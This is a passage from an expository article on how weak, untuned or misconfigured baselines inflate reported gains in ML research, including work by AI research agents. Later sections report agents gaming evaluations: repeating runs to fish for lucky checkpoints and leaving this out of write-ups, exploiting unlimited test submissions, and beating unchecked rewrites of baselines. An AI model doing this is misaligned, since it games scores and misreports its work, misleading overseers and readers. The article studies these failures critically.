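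Giving every method the same expert prompt doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt to the simple methods, both did worse than with the bare description: random sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. They suspect that somebody wrote the prompt's hints after seeing ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes, which other methods may not make. An earlier version of their work used a different prompt, which included a function that computes the largest possible radii exactly. With that prompt and 1,000 samples, random sampling found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve. The fair arrangement may be to give every method a bare prompt, as in their main experiments, or to put equal effort into writing a good prompt for each.

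How people formulate a problem can matter even more. One of the nine problems is to lower a bound by adjusting the coefficients of a certain family of functions. Mathematicians had brought the bound to 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger family of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by almost 20 times as much as the search had.

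Simple baselines were missing for so long partly because papers like AlphaEvolve's present a search method together with the discoveries made with it. The discoveries may be real and valuable, but as Gideoni and colleagues point out, they don't show that the search method was good. A search over the same space using less compute might have found them too.

### Majority vote and the single agent

Code evolution can also design scaffolds, which here are sequences of language-model calls that together answer a question. Gideoni and colleagues searched for scaffolds to help a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tried random sampling, ShinkaEvolve and an older system called ADAS. Each scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question. The hand-written baseline was a majority vote, which runs the model on the question five or ten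 times and takes the most common answer.

These searches chose scaffolds using the 2024 competition. On the 2025 competition, which served as the test, every chosen scaffold did worse than the majority vote. The scaffolds' accuracy dropped by more than 10% from 2024 to 2025, while the majority vote's dropped by only about 5%, so harder questions probably explain some of the scaffolds' drop but not all of it.

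Most of the rest was luck. AIME has 30 questions a year, and the searches tested each scaffold on them three times. With only 90 answers, accuracy varies a lot between tests of the same scaffold, and the highest-scoring of 50 or more scaffolds is likely to be a lucky one. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winners ten times, their scores on the 2024 questions fell as well, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was no better than the one from random sampling.

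They then changed the search to give the most promising scaffolds extra tests before choosing a winner. With this change, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer majority vote. A search of this kind can cost hundreds of dollars, which is a lot to spend to match a rule that can be stated in one sentence. If the comparison had left out the vote and included only other searched scaffolds, this one would have looked like an improvement.

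A single agent is the obvious simple baseline for a system in which several agents work together. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that when all the agents are copies of the same language model with different instructions, a single agent can play the roles in turn and perform as well at lower cost. The single agent even matched an automatically optimized workflow that mixed different models.

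*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent set-ups with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1. One set-up, in which agents debate their answers, beat the single agent by 9.67 points on the programming test HumanEval, so a study using only that test would have favoured debate. Across all ten benchmarks, debate scored 1.96 points lower than the single agent and used 1.39 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for).

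### A genetic algorithm that won on the wrong measure

A simple baseline can also look better than it is. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve Python programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes. These codes spread information across many error-prone qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, so that a computer can correct errors. A code uses n physical qubits to protect k qubits of information. Its distance d is the smallest number of qubit errors that can change that information undetected. A good code has high k and d relative to n.

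To find out how much the language models contributed, the researchers ran a genetic algorithm on the same kind of program. The algorithm makes mechanical changes, such as altering a number or copying a block of code, and keeps the programs that score better. The researchers scored each search by adding up the largest k it found at each of eight code layouts. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037 over five runs, 47% higher than the 704 reached by the best language-model search. It used 14,000 evaluations, compared with 213,000 for the language-model search.

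Another language-model search also reached 704 with about 50,000 evaluations, so the difference in budget is less extreme than those two figures suggest. A third language-model search used 15,690 evaluations, close to the genetic algorithm's budget, and reached only 464. On this measure, the genetic algorithm was clearly the better search.

But the measure ignores distance, and all of the codes behind the genetic algorithm's score had a distance of at most 2. A code with distance 2 can reveal that a single error has happened but can't correct it. Researchers often rate these codes by kd²/n, which rewards both properties. The genetic algorithm had pushed k to its maximum of n/2, so with d = 2 its codes score

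(n/2) × 2² / n = 2

at any size. The language-model searches found codes that scored up to 8, or 12 if one counts a code that turned out to be two copies of a known one.

The genetic algorithm was at a disadvantage because it received no information about distance. The language-model searches did receive distance estimates, although for some codes these were up to 12 times too high. The result shows that a language model isn't needed to maximize k, but its value for finding useful codes remains uncertain until somebody tests a genetic algorithm with the same distance feedback and budget. None of the new codes of the standard type, including the doubled one, matched the best score already known from human work at its size.

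### When the extra machinery pays

Code evolution has beaten plain sampling in some careful comparisons. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used ShinkaEvolve, which Lange helped develop, to write faster programs for least squares, the standard problem of fitting a linear formula to data with the smallest squared error. They gave evolution and random sampling the same prompt, the same starting program and 200 attempts each.

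On one task, evolution produced a program 1.71 times as fast as the starting program, while the best of 200 random samples was 1.48 times as fast, so the evolved program was about 1.16 times as fast as the sampled one. On a second task, this ratio was 1.15. These gains matter to someone who solves the same kind of problem thousands of times, but random sampling alone achieved most of the improvement over the starting program.

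The advantage also varied with how Pirazzini and Lange divided the 200 attempts. On the second task, two separate evolutionary runs of 100 attempts produced a slower program than random sampling. One would expect two shorter runs to fall between one long run and pure sampling, so luck may account for part of a 15% difference. The prompt had a much larger effect. When they gave random sampling a more basic starting program and less information, 200 attempts brought no improvement on either task.

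Pirazzini and Lange also included a baseline that is easy to forget, an ordinary automated tuner. It needs no language model and can adjust settings that many least-squares programs have, such as when to stop. Evolution beat the tuner, but they call the gain over a well-prepared tuner modest. Preparing the tuner took expert knowledge, because somebody had to list all the options worth trying. Tuning the evolved program made it 1.11 times as fast as before.

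Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) found a larger advantage for evolution in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*. Their programs divide a mobile-phone cell's capacity between services, some of which have a guaranteed speed. In a simulation with four guaranteed-speed services, each method got ten runs of 64 attempts. The methods were scored on 200 simulated recordings not used in the search. In the scores below, 0% is the performance of a simple fixed rule, and 100% is that of a controller with perfect knowledge of current radio conditions.

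| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the fixed rule | 51.0% |
| Hand-written expert rule | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert rule | 64.9% |

Evolution from scratch scored about twice as high as sampling. Results varied widely between runs, and the gap is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. The expert rule beat both methods by a wide margin, and evolution that started from the rule improved on it by 6 points. Comparing evolution only with sampling would have left out the strongest simple method. The expert rule did have some advantages, because it used a formula for the radio link that was missing from the language model's prompt, and the researchers had tuned it over nine settings.

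The same study shows how much a reported gain depends on the baseline. In a test on real radio equipment with one guaranteed service, the evolved program gave ordinary traffic 228.6 megabits per second when the guaranteed service lost its signal, 44.5% more than the 158.2 achieved by the best fixed division of capacity. A small neural network trained by trial and error in the same simulator reached 235.6. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari report both results and prefer the evolved program because network operators can read and edit it, which is a reasonable argument for the program but not evidence that it performs better.

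Neither study tried sequential sampling, so evolution may have beaten random sampling mainly because the model could see and revise earlier programs, and choosing those programs by score may have added little. The Kaggle results of Gideoni and colleagues make this worth checking.

Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee equal costs either. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) notes that each old program in a prompt adds to the cost of writing the next one. It therefore counts the tokens from every call in a search, including calls that only write notes or check whether an idea is new. The evolutionary prompts in the mobile-network study contained an earlier program and details of its performance, so sampling could have made more than 64 attempts for the same money. Counting attempts makes more sense when testing a program takes more resources than writing it, as it can with large least-squares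 problems.

On this evidence, evolution is most likely to help when first drafts are poor but can be improved step by step, and when the score is reliable enough to show which changes helped. The mobile-network task meets both conditions. In a simpler version of it, none of 144 programs, each written in a single attempt, beat the best fixed division of capacity, but evolution found one that did. Evolution helps less when a few hundred samples already reach the limit set by the problem's formulation, as in several of the mathematical problems, or when the score is as noisy as it was for the AIME scaffolds.

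Results also depend on the size of the budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying both the number of separate starts and the number of revisions after each start. On one task, the strategy that ranked last with one start ranked first with forty. On another, the best number of revisions was well below what researchers commonly use, and the rest of the budget would have been better spent on new starts.

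## Unequal tuning, compute and model size

A well-chosen baseline can still lose unfairly if the new method gets more attempts, longer training or a larger model. Extra attempts are the easiest to overlook, because papers usually report only the best one.

### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose an agent tries several configurations of one method, and their scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If the agent keeps the best of n configurations, that score will on average exceed the mean by e(n) × σ, where

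e(n) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here z is a score measured in standard deviations from the mean, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a configuration scores below z. For a configuration to win with score z, the other n − 1 must all score lower, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula multiplies by n because any of the n configurations could win.

| Configurations tried | Average gain from keeping the best | Gain in points if σ = 0.5 |
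|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 1.12 |
| 200 | 2.75σ | 1.37 |

So an agent that tries 50 configurations of its own method and runs the baseline once can expect a lead of about 1.12 points, even if the two methods are equally good. Later attempts add less than early ones, and going from 50 to 200 adds only 0.25 points. For the same reason, a little tuning of the baseline removes much of the unfairness. Trying ten baseline configurations instead of one cuts the expected lead from 1.12 points to 0.36.

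These extra points can be real. If the configurations differ in learning rate, the winning model probably has a better one and will keep most of its lead on new data, which benefits anyone who uses it. (Differences that come only from random seeds tend to vanish when someone repeats the runs.) But the same search would have improved the baseline too, so these points are part of the baseline shortfall rather than an effect of the new idea.

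Real scores need not follow a bell curve. Dodge and colleagues, in *Show Your Work* (2019), gave a formula that works directly from the scores a researcher has recorded. List the N scores from lowest, s₁, to highest, s_N. Then

expected best of n trials = Σ sᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The term (i/N)ⁿ is the chance that n random draws from the list, with repeats allowed, all score sᵢ or lower. Subtracting the chance that all n draws come from places below sᵢ on the list leaves the chance that sᵢ is the best draw.

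Suppose five settings of a baseline scored 80, 81, 81.5, 82 and 83. A paper would normally report 83, but the expected best score is 81.5 for one random trial, 82.06 for two and 82.63 for five. If a paper plots the expected best score against the number of trials for both methods, readers can compare them at any budget up to N. The formula can't show what 50 trials of a baseline would have achieved if only five were run, because its answer never exceeds the highest recorded score.

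### Stopping as soon as the baseline loses

The improvement stage of Jr. AI Scientist, by Miyai and colleagues, runs for up to 50 iterations and stops as soon as a version beats the baseline. Each iteration starts from either the first working version of the idea or the best version so far, chosen at random. The coding agent suggests a change and writes the code, and the system runs it. Only the new method changes, so the baseline's score stays fixed.

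If each attempt has a chance p of beating the baseline, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 50, the agent has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 14th attempt. With p = 1% and k = 50, it is still 39%.

An idea with a 5% chance of success per attempt is quite unpromising. On the bell curve, the baseline scores 1.64σ above the average attempt. With σ = 0.5, the agent's typical version is 0.8 points worse than the baseline, yet 92% of such projects would produce a version that beats it within 50 attempts. The average winning margin would be only about 0.2 points, because the agent stops at its first success instead of looking for the best of the 50. AI reviewers' complaints about this system's papers included small gains, though weak ideas or strong baselines would also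 produce them.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the system's attempts are not independent, because many start from the best version so far. If that version really is better, later attempts start closer to the baseline and are more likely to beat it. If it only had a lucky run, they start no closer than before. An agent may also try nearly the same change several times, so 50 attempts may count for fewer than 50 independent ones. The figure could therefore be higher or lower than 92%, but a loop of this length can often beat a fixed baseline without a good idea. Spending another 50 attempts on tuning the baseline would show how much the idea contributed.

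### Results that shrank under a matched budget

In one documented case, an agent corrected such a comparison itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to its language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and further credit for renting graphics processors (GPUs). The human researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

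In one experiment, the agent tested whether people can control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and treated each resulting change in the weights as a direction to push the model in. The main alternative is activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the signals inside the model while it runs.

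An automated reviewer scored an early draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments called for in the review. It later used three high-end GPUs to give a rival steering method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the finished paper, wrote that it now basically conceded that changing the weights was no better than activation steering "when capacity is matched". Capacity is roughly how much a method can learn, and it depends largely on the number of parameters, the values the method can adjust. A method with more parameters may perform better for that reason alone, which is why Melis and colleagues held the number equal when they compared the LSTM with its successors.

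The agent reported the reversal honestly, but Africa still scored the paper 2 out of 6, mainly because of poorly justified data and measurements, unclear writing and a lack of practical use. A shortage of resources had not delayed the fair test, since the agent finished with nearly two thirds of its language-model credit unspent. This single case shows that an agent can match budgets when it looks for flaws in its own result, but not that agents usually do so.

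Training time can differ even when two methods run for the same number of steps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training and beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch's researchers then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which the model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

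The best result came from GPT-5.6 Sol. On a generous assessment, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, so it used more computing time than the competing methods. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of elapsed training time, the figure fell to 15%.

Extra time may not explain the whole drop, because the 15% covers only what Owen and Bye call the "in-scope portion" of Sol's method. Sol and the other agent, Claude Fable 5, had both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely, and Owen and Bye excluded such gains. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A reader who doesn't know how many runs an agent made can't apply the arithmetic above or tell that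 it is needed.

### Seven days of tuning against 800 hours

The effort on each side can also differ when the people who build an agent system compare it with earlier human methods. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on a problem from AI alignment: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

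PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

where s is the strong model's score after learning from the weak teacher, w is the teacher's own score, and c is the score that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak teacher did no harm.

| | Human-tuned baselines | Agents' methods |
|---|---|---|
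| Who did the work | Two of the researchers | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Total effort | 14 person-days, for four earlier methods | 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 |
| Best PGR on chat data | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The people had an average of 3.5 person-days for each earlier method. If they worked eight hours a day, they had 112 hours across all the methods, or about a seventh of the agents' time. This ratio is only a rough guide, because an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, and much of either can go into waiting for training runs.

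The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect let the agents use the test data to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

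One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined predictions from 16 separately trained models. Averaging several models often improves accuracy by itself, so a matched comparison would also average 16 models for the baseline.

Unequal effort probably doesn't explain most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. To close that gap, tuning would have to raise the best baseline's PGR fourfold, far more than repeated trials would be expected to add unless the settings mattered enormously. The agents' best idea also worked on separate mathematics and programming data, where Wen and colleagues allowed hyperparameter tuning but no changes to the method. The experiment didn't include a team of nine agents that spent 800 hours tuning the four earlier methods, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from new ideas and how much from a longer search.

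The agents' large lead came from experiments on models that are small by current standards, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and it did not carry over in one attempt with a larger model. Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so.

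### How well agents tune

An agent might leave a baseline untuned because it favours its own idea, or because it does little tuning of any kind. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second cause in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*. They tested AIDE and ML-Master, two agents that search through many versions of a program, on nine tabular prediction tasks. Each run had two hours on 22 processor cores. The agents often stopped after a few working solutions and skipped hyperparameter tuning, even with much of their time left.

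Au and colleagues then told the agents to tune by starting with standard settings, running low-compute trials to find out which hyperparameters mattered, and concentrating on those. They also tried changing the search to favour well-tuned programs. With the instructions, AIDE's scores improved on seven of the nine tasks, by as much as 0.384 on the Kaggle competition S5E8.

The gain of 0.384 on S5E8 appears to have little to do with tuning. Without the instructions, six of AIDE's ten runs on that task produced a valid result, and those six averaged 0.969. If the four failures count as zero, the average of all ten falls to 0.581. Adding 0.384 gives 0.965, slightly below the average of the successful runs. The same explanation fits the second-largest gain, 0.218 on S5E12, almost exactly. On two other tasks, predicting wine quality and the fate of passengers on a fictional spaceship, the same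 calculation leaves about 0.03 that better tuning could explain. The main benefit of the instructions may have been fewer failed runs.

The intervention did not help ML-Master and sometimes made it worse. ML-Master's own prompt already specified 10 to 15 tuning trials, and the new instructions led it to use tuning tools that were incompatible with the installed software and crashed. In one run it hit the same error up to 12 times in a row. All these experiments used GPT-5-mini, a small model, because repeating them with a leading model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. The results may therefore understate what current agents do.

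Both agents were trying to get the best score, not preparing baselines for a paper. An agent that skips tuning on the model it is scored on seems unlikely to tune a baseline more carefully, but these experiments didn't test that.

Agents that do tune can often beat a fixed baseline without any new idea. In *AgentHPOBench*, Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) took 30 experiments from public research code and chose a starting configuration for each. An agent then had five attempts to improve on that configuration. The agent could see the results and logs of earlier runs, but could change only hyperparameters, not the method, data or test. To save compute, most runs used about a tenth of the original training.

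Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished above the baseline on 23 of the 30 tasks. Random search, which picks settings without looking at earlier results, did so 48.9% of the time. Huai and colleagues scored only the last of five attempts, so this is roughly the chance that a single random configuration beats the baseline. It is almost ten times the 5% assumed above for Jr. AI Scientist. If the chance were the same on every task and the attempts were independent, the best of five random configurations would beat the baseline 97% of the time. The true figure must be lower, because the chance varies between tasks and is low on some of them.

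Huai and colleagues deliberately left room for improvement by using baselines that scored below the result in the original paper or code on every task. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is that published result, with each task's score limited to between −1 and 1, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41. With full-length training it averaged 0.47 and, as in the short runs, beat the baseline on 23 tasks, so short training does not explain why the baselines could be beaten. Someone who compared a new method with these starting configurations could report an improvement on most tasks after five rounds of tuning.

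The agents varied a good deal in tuning skill. GPT-5.5 beat the baseline on 20 tasks, while several others found a good configuration early and then moved away from it. Research agents normally keep their best result, so they would avoid that loss and beat the baseline more often than the agents did here.

### The long argument over optimizers

Human researchers have had the same problem with optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. They have proposed more than a hundred, usually claiming that the new one beats older ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) argues that these claims are hard to trust because whoever proposes an optimizer also controls the baselines. Careless experiments take the least work and tend to produce the most impressive results, and even a researcher acting in good faith can choose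 a training schedule that happens to suit the new method.

They list several cases in which other researchers tuned the older method and cast doubt on a claimed advantage:

- RAdam, a modified version of the popular optimizer Adam, beat Adam in its original paper. Adam later did as well or slightly better with a properly tuned warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually.
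- LARS and LAMB were supposed to be necessary for training on very large batches of data. With careful tuning, an older method called Nesterov momentum trained an image classifier about as fast as LARS with batches of up to 32,768 images, and Adam outperformed LAMB on the language model BERT.
- For about a decade, researchers tested complex optimizers on one particular compression network, where they expected a large lead over simpler ones. A 2022 study found that some simpler ones also worked reasonably well with enough tuning, and argued that improvements to their design could practically eliminate the gap.

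To find out which parts of tuning matter, Dahl and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each of four standard optimizers on eight tasks, including speech recognition, translation and image classification. Even the setting that worked best across all eight tasks did 17% to 24% worse on at least one of them, depending on the optimizer, than settings chosen for that task. A baseline run with settings from a paper on another problem could be at a similar disadvantage.

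Giving both methods the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam, twice with 20 trials. One search covered learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005, and the other covered 0.000005 to 0.02, with a wider range for weight decay as well. Both searches included good settings, but 20 trials cover a wide range more sparsely, and the narrow search did better on all eight tasks. For one image classifier, the typical error was 22.0% with the narrow search and 23.6% with the wide one. A researcher who gave the new method the narrow range and the baseline the wide one could therefore report a gain of 1.6 points even if both used the same optimizer and 20 trials.

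A baseline tuned for the lowest error can be a poor baseline for training speed. Many papers tune for the lowest error and train for longer than necessary, because their comparisons don't penalize extra training. A later paper that reaches the same error sooner may then claim a faster method. Dahl and colleagues cut training steps by 20% without a new algorithm. They trained an image classifier with AdamW for 233,333 steps and again for 186,666, adjusting the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The typical errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference too small to detect reliably between single runs.

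*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested claims that several newer optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. After each optimizer was carefully tuned separately, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Tuning the baseline therefore reduced the claimed advantage but did not eliminate it. A comparison on small models alone would also have overestimated the advantage on larger ones.

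Dahl and colleagues responded to this problem with AlgoPerf, a competition in which people submit optimizers and the best entries become baselines for later entrants. Entrants have a strong incentive to tune their own methods well, so older methods can have someone motivated to tune them, which they lack in an ordinary paper. In the main version of the contest, each entry gets 20 tuning trials per task, and entrants must state their search ranges in advance. The score depends on how quickly the entry reaches a target accuracy on identical hardware.

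### When equal trials are unfair

It is easy to check that both methods got the same number of trials, but they can still use different amounts of compute, as with code evolution and sampling. AlgoPerf measures wall-clock time for this reason. Dahl and colleagues considered counting training steps but rejected it because an entrant can redefine a step to include more work. However, measuring time also rewards skilful programming, and the comparison is meaningful only when both methods run on the same machine.

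Crashes also make trial counts misleading. In the runs that Au and colleagues examined, only 54.7% of the programs AIDE wrote ran without an error. Fifty attempts at a complicated new method may therefore yield far fewer usable scores than 50 settings of a baseline whose code already works. If many of the attempts went into fixing bugs, counting them all overstates how much more tuning the new method received than the baseline.

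Methods also differ in how much tuning they need. Suppose an old method averages 82.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 across its settings. A new one averages 82.0 but has more settings that matter, so its standard deviation is 1.0. The formula for the best of n trials then gives these expected scores:

| Trials for each method | Old method | New method | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.60 | 82.00 | −0.6 |
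| 5 | 83.18 | 83.16 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 83.37 | 83.54 | +0.2 |
| 50 | 83.72 | 84.25 | +0.5 |

Every row is a fair comparison in that both methods get the same number of trials, but the winner depends on the row. The results change again if a trial of the new method takes twice as much compute. With the compute needed for ten trials of the old method, the new one gets five trials and trails by 0.2 points. With the compute needed for 50, it gets 25 and leads by 0.2. A researcher with a large compute budget should therefore choose the new method, and one with a small budget should keep the old one. Plotting each method's score against compute would show this, but a single pair of scores would not.

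A small equal tuning budget can hide what a promising but sensitive method can do. Dahl and colleagues accept this because they treat the tuning procedure as part of the method. By their standard, a method that needs 200 trials to do well is worse for anyone who can run only 20. In their tests, AdamW and a close relative scored higher than two older optimizers, largely because good search ranges for the older ones were hard to find. This standard is sensible for choosing a tool but less suited to early research, where the question may be whether an idea can work at all and a larger budget for both sides is more informative.

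Both established and new methods benefit from work done before the experiment. An established method has had years of tuning by other people, and popular networks may have evolved to suit it. Dahl and colleagues point out that Adam does well on networks whose designers used Adam. A new method benefits from the variants its inventors tried and discarded before the official trials, and sometimes, as in code evolution, from a prompt full of expert hints. Human researchers rarely record this effort, and Dahl and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to quantify. Agents leave a much fuller record. Wen and colleagues note that their agents' logs contain every failed idea and abandoned setting by default, and transcripts of the InnovationEval agents showed that they had repeated their runs knowing this would inflate their scores.

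## Misconfigured and outdated reference implementations

A sensible baseline that gets as much tuning and compute as the new method can still score too low because of a mistake in its code or settings. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the program often runs to the end and produces a believable number. The usual sign is a score below the published one, but most mistakes leave other traces too.

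| Fault | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten code | The rewrite has a bug or leaves out a detail of the original | The released code scores higher on the same data |
| Defaults meant for another setting | A library's standard settings suit a different task, model or amount of data | The score jumps when somebody copies the settings of the original experiment |
| Old version | The installed release lacks later fixes | The current release scores differently, or the log contains warnings about outdated functions |
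| Wrong prompt format or answer parser | The grader marks correct answers wrong because it can't read them | Many answers count as blank or cut off, and some of them turn out to be correct |
| Wrong numerical precision | Coarse numbers damage the result, or needlessly exact ones waste time | One setting sharply changes the accuracy or the running time |

A published score is only a rough check, because it can be too low. Rendle and colleagues re-ran matrix factorization on MovieLens and got far better results than the papers they were checking had reported.

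### Rewriting code that already exists

Kirgis and colleagues found a rewritten baseline in their other experiment with an unpublished research question. The agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that reads labelled rows from a table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Its accuracy can drop unnoticed when the new rows differ from the labelled ones. The alarm had to go off when accuracy dropped, but not when the data changed without hurting accuracy.

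The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and recommended a simple test based on the model's predictions. According to its paper, this test beat two existing detectors, Detectron and D3M, on artificially altered data. But the agent's AI reviewer objected that the agent had beaten only its own reimplementations, which is weaker evidence than beating the released code. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who had worked on the same question and reviewed the finished paper, asked why the agent had rewritten D3M when its code was public, and asked for the rewrite to be checked against the original.

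Nguyen considered the win over the two detectors the paper's only respectable result, but it depended on rewrites of the detectors that nobody had checked against the originals. The rewrites may have worked as well, but without that check the true lead is unknown. The agent left both detectors out when it used data with real changes, where its own test's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

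Some rewriting may have been hard to avoid, because methods like D3M assume a classifier with fixed weights and TabPFN works differently. But the agent could have run the original and rewritten versions on an ordinary classifier to see whether they agreed. It finished with 59% of its language-model budget unspent, so it could have afforded this check.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code, a coding agent, ran the experiments. In one attempt, the agent's rewrite of existing code clearly failed. That project aimed to improve Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. Dreamer's original code uses the TensorFlow library, but the agent took a mention of modern machine-learning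 practices in its instructions as a reason to rewrite the whole method in PyTorch, which is more popular.

Some of the resulting bugs were obvious. The part that draws images should have produced 64 × 64 pixels, but it produced 31 × 31, then 79 × 79 after a first repair. A worse bug was less obvious because it caused no such mismatch. The code passed zeros in place of the real rewards, so the critic, the component that learns which situations lead to reward, had nothing to learn from. The agent had also planned to train on a fixed set of recordings of random behaviour, although Dreamer has to gather new experience as it improves.

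The baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks, but the agents went ahead with the comparison. This didn't lead to a false claim, partly because the new method was also broken and partly because the agent that evaluated the results rejected the experiment. A 95% gap is hard to overlook, but a bug that lowered the baseline's score by 5% could have given the new method a publishable lead.

A weak reimplementation can also produce a false negative result. The only successful project of the four led to an Agents4Science conference paper on semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's answers to a repeated question vary in meaning. Other researchers had used it to detect made-up answers. The agents tested whether it could detect jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, and reported that it missed 85% to 98% of them and did worse than simpler methods.

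The agents had adapted the original method to work without access to a model's internals, measuring similarity of meaning differently. One of the conference's AI reviewers pointed out that their variant differs from the standard method, and the paper limits its conclusion to that variant. The conclusion is reasonable with this limit, which also makes readers less likely to reject the standard method because of an adaptation its inventors never proposed.

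### What agents fall back on

Trehan and Chopra attribute the Dreamer rewrite to their agents' broader tendency to revert to whatever was common in the language model's training data, even when the instructions specified something else.

For a project on the cooperative card game Hanabi, the agent chose a DeepMind library that nobody maintains anymore. People told it to use an alternative, but when the new code hit an unrelated error, the agent blamed the alternative and switched back. The agent also kept using an outdated command for Modal, the cloud service that ran the experiments, although its instructions included the current documentation. With a set of jailbreak prompts that stores background text in a separate field, the agent at first loaded only the usual prompt and response columns. Testing a model on these incomplete prompts would differ from the published test.

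The baselines involved many hyperparameters, and the agent often made up values for them instead of looking them up in the plan. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to long sessions, in which the agent lost track of earlier decisions. Poor knowledge of the field was a separate problem. For the Dreamer project, the agents used a baseline model built for discrete inputs on a task with continuous controls, such as how hard to push.

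Most of these mistakes caused crashes and delays instead of false wins. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from only four projects, each attempted once or twice with models from 2025. But the habit could plausibly harm baselines more than new methods. An agent can write a well-known method from memory, including old library calls and settings from popular tutorials, but it has to work from the plan when the idea is new. Trehan and Chopra didn't test whether the errors affected baselines more.

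### What a fast kernel is faster than

Agents also write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out one step of a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. The usual measure of success is the speedup,

speedup = t_ref / t_new

where t_ref is the time a reference program takes and t_new is the time the new kernel takes. The reference program is the baseline, and the speedup looks larger when the reference is slow.

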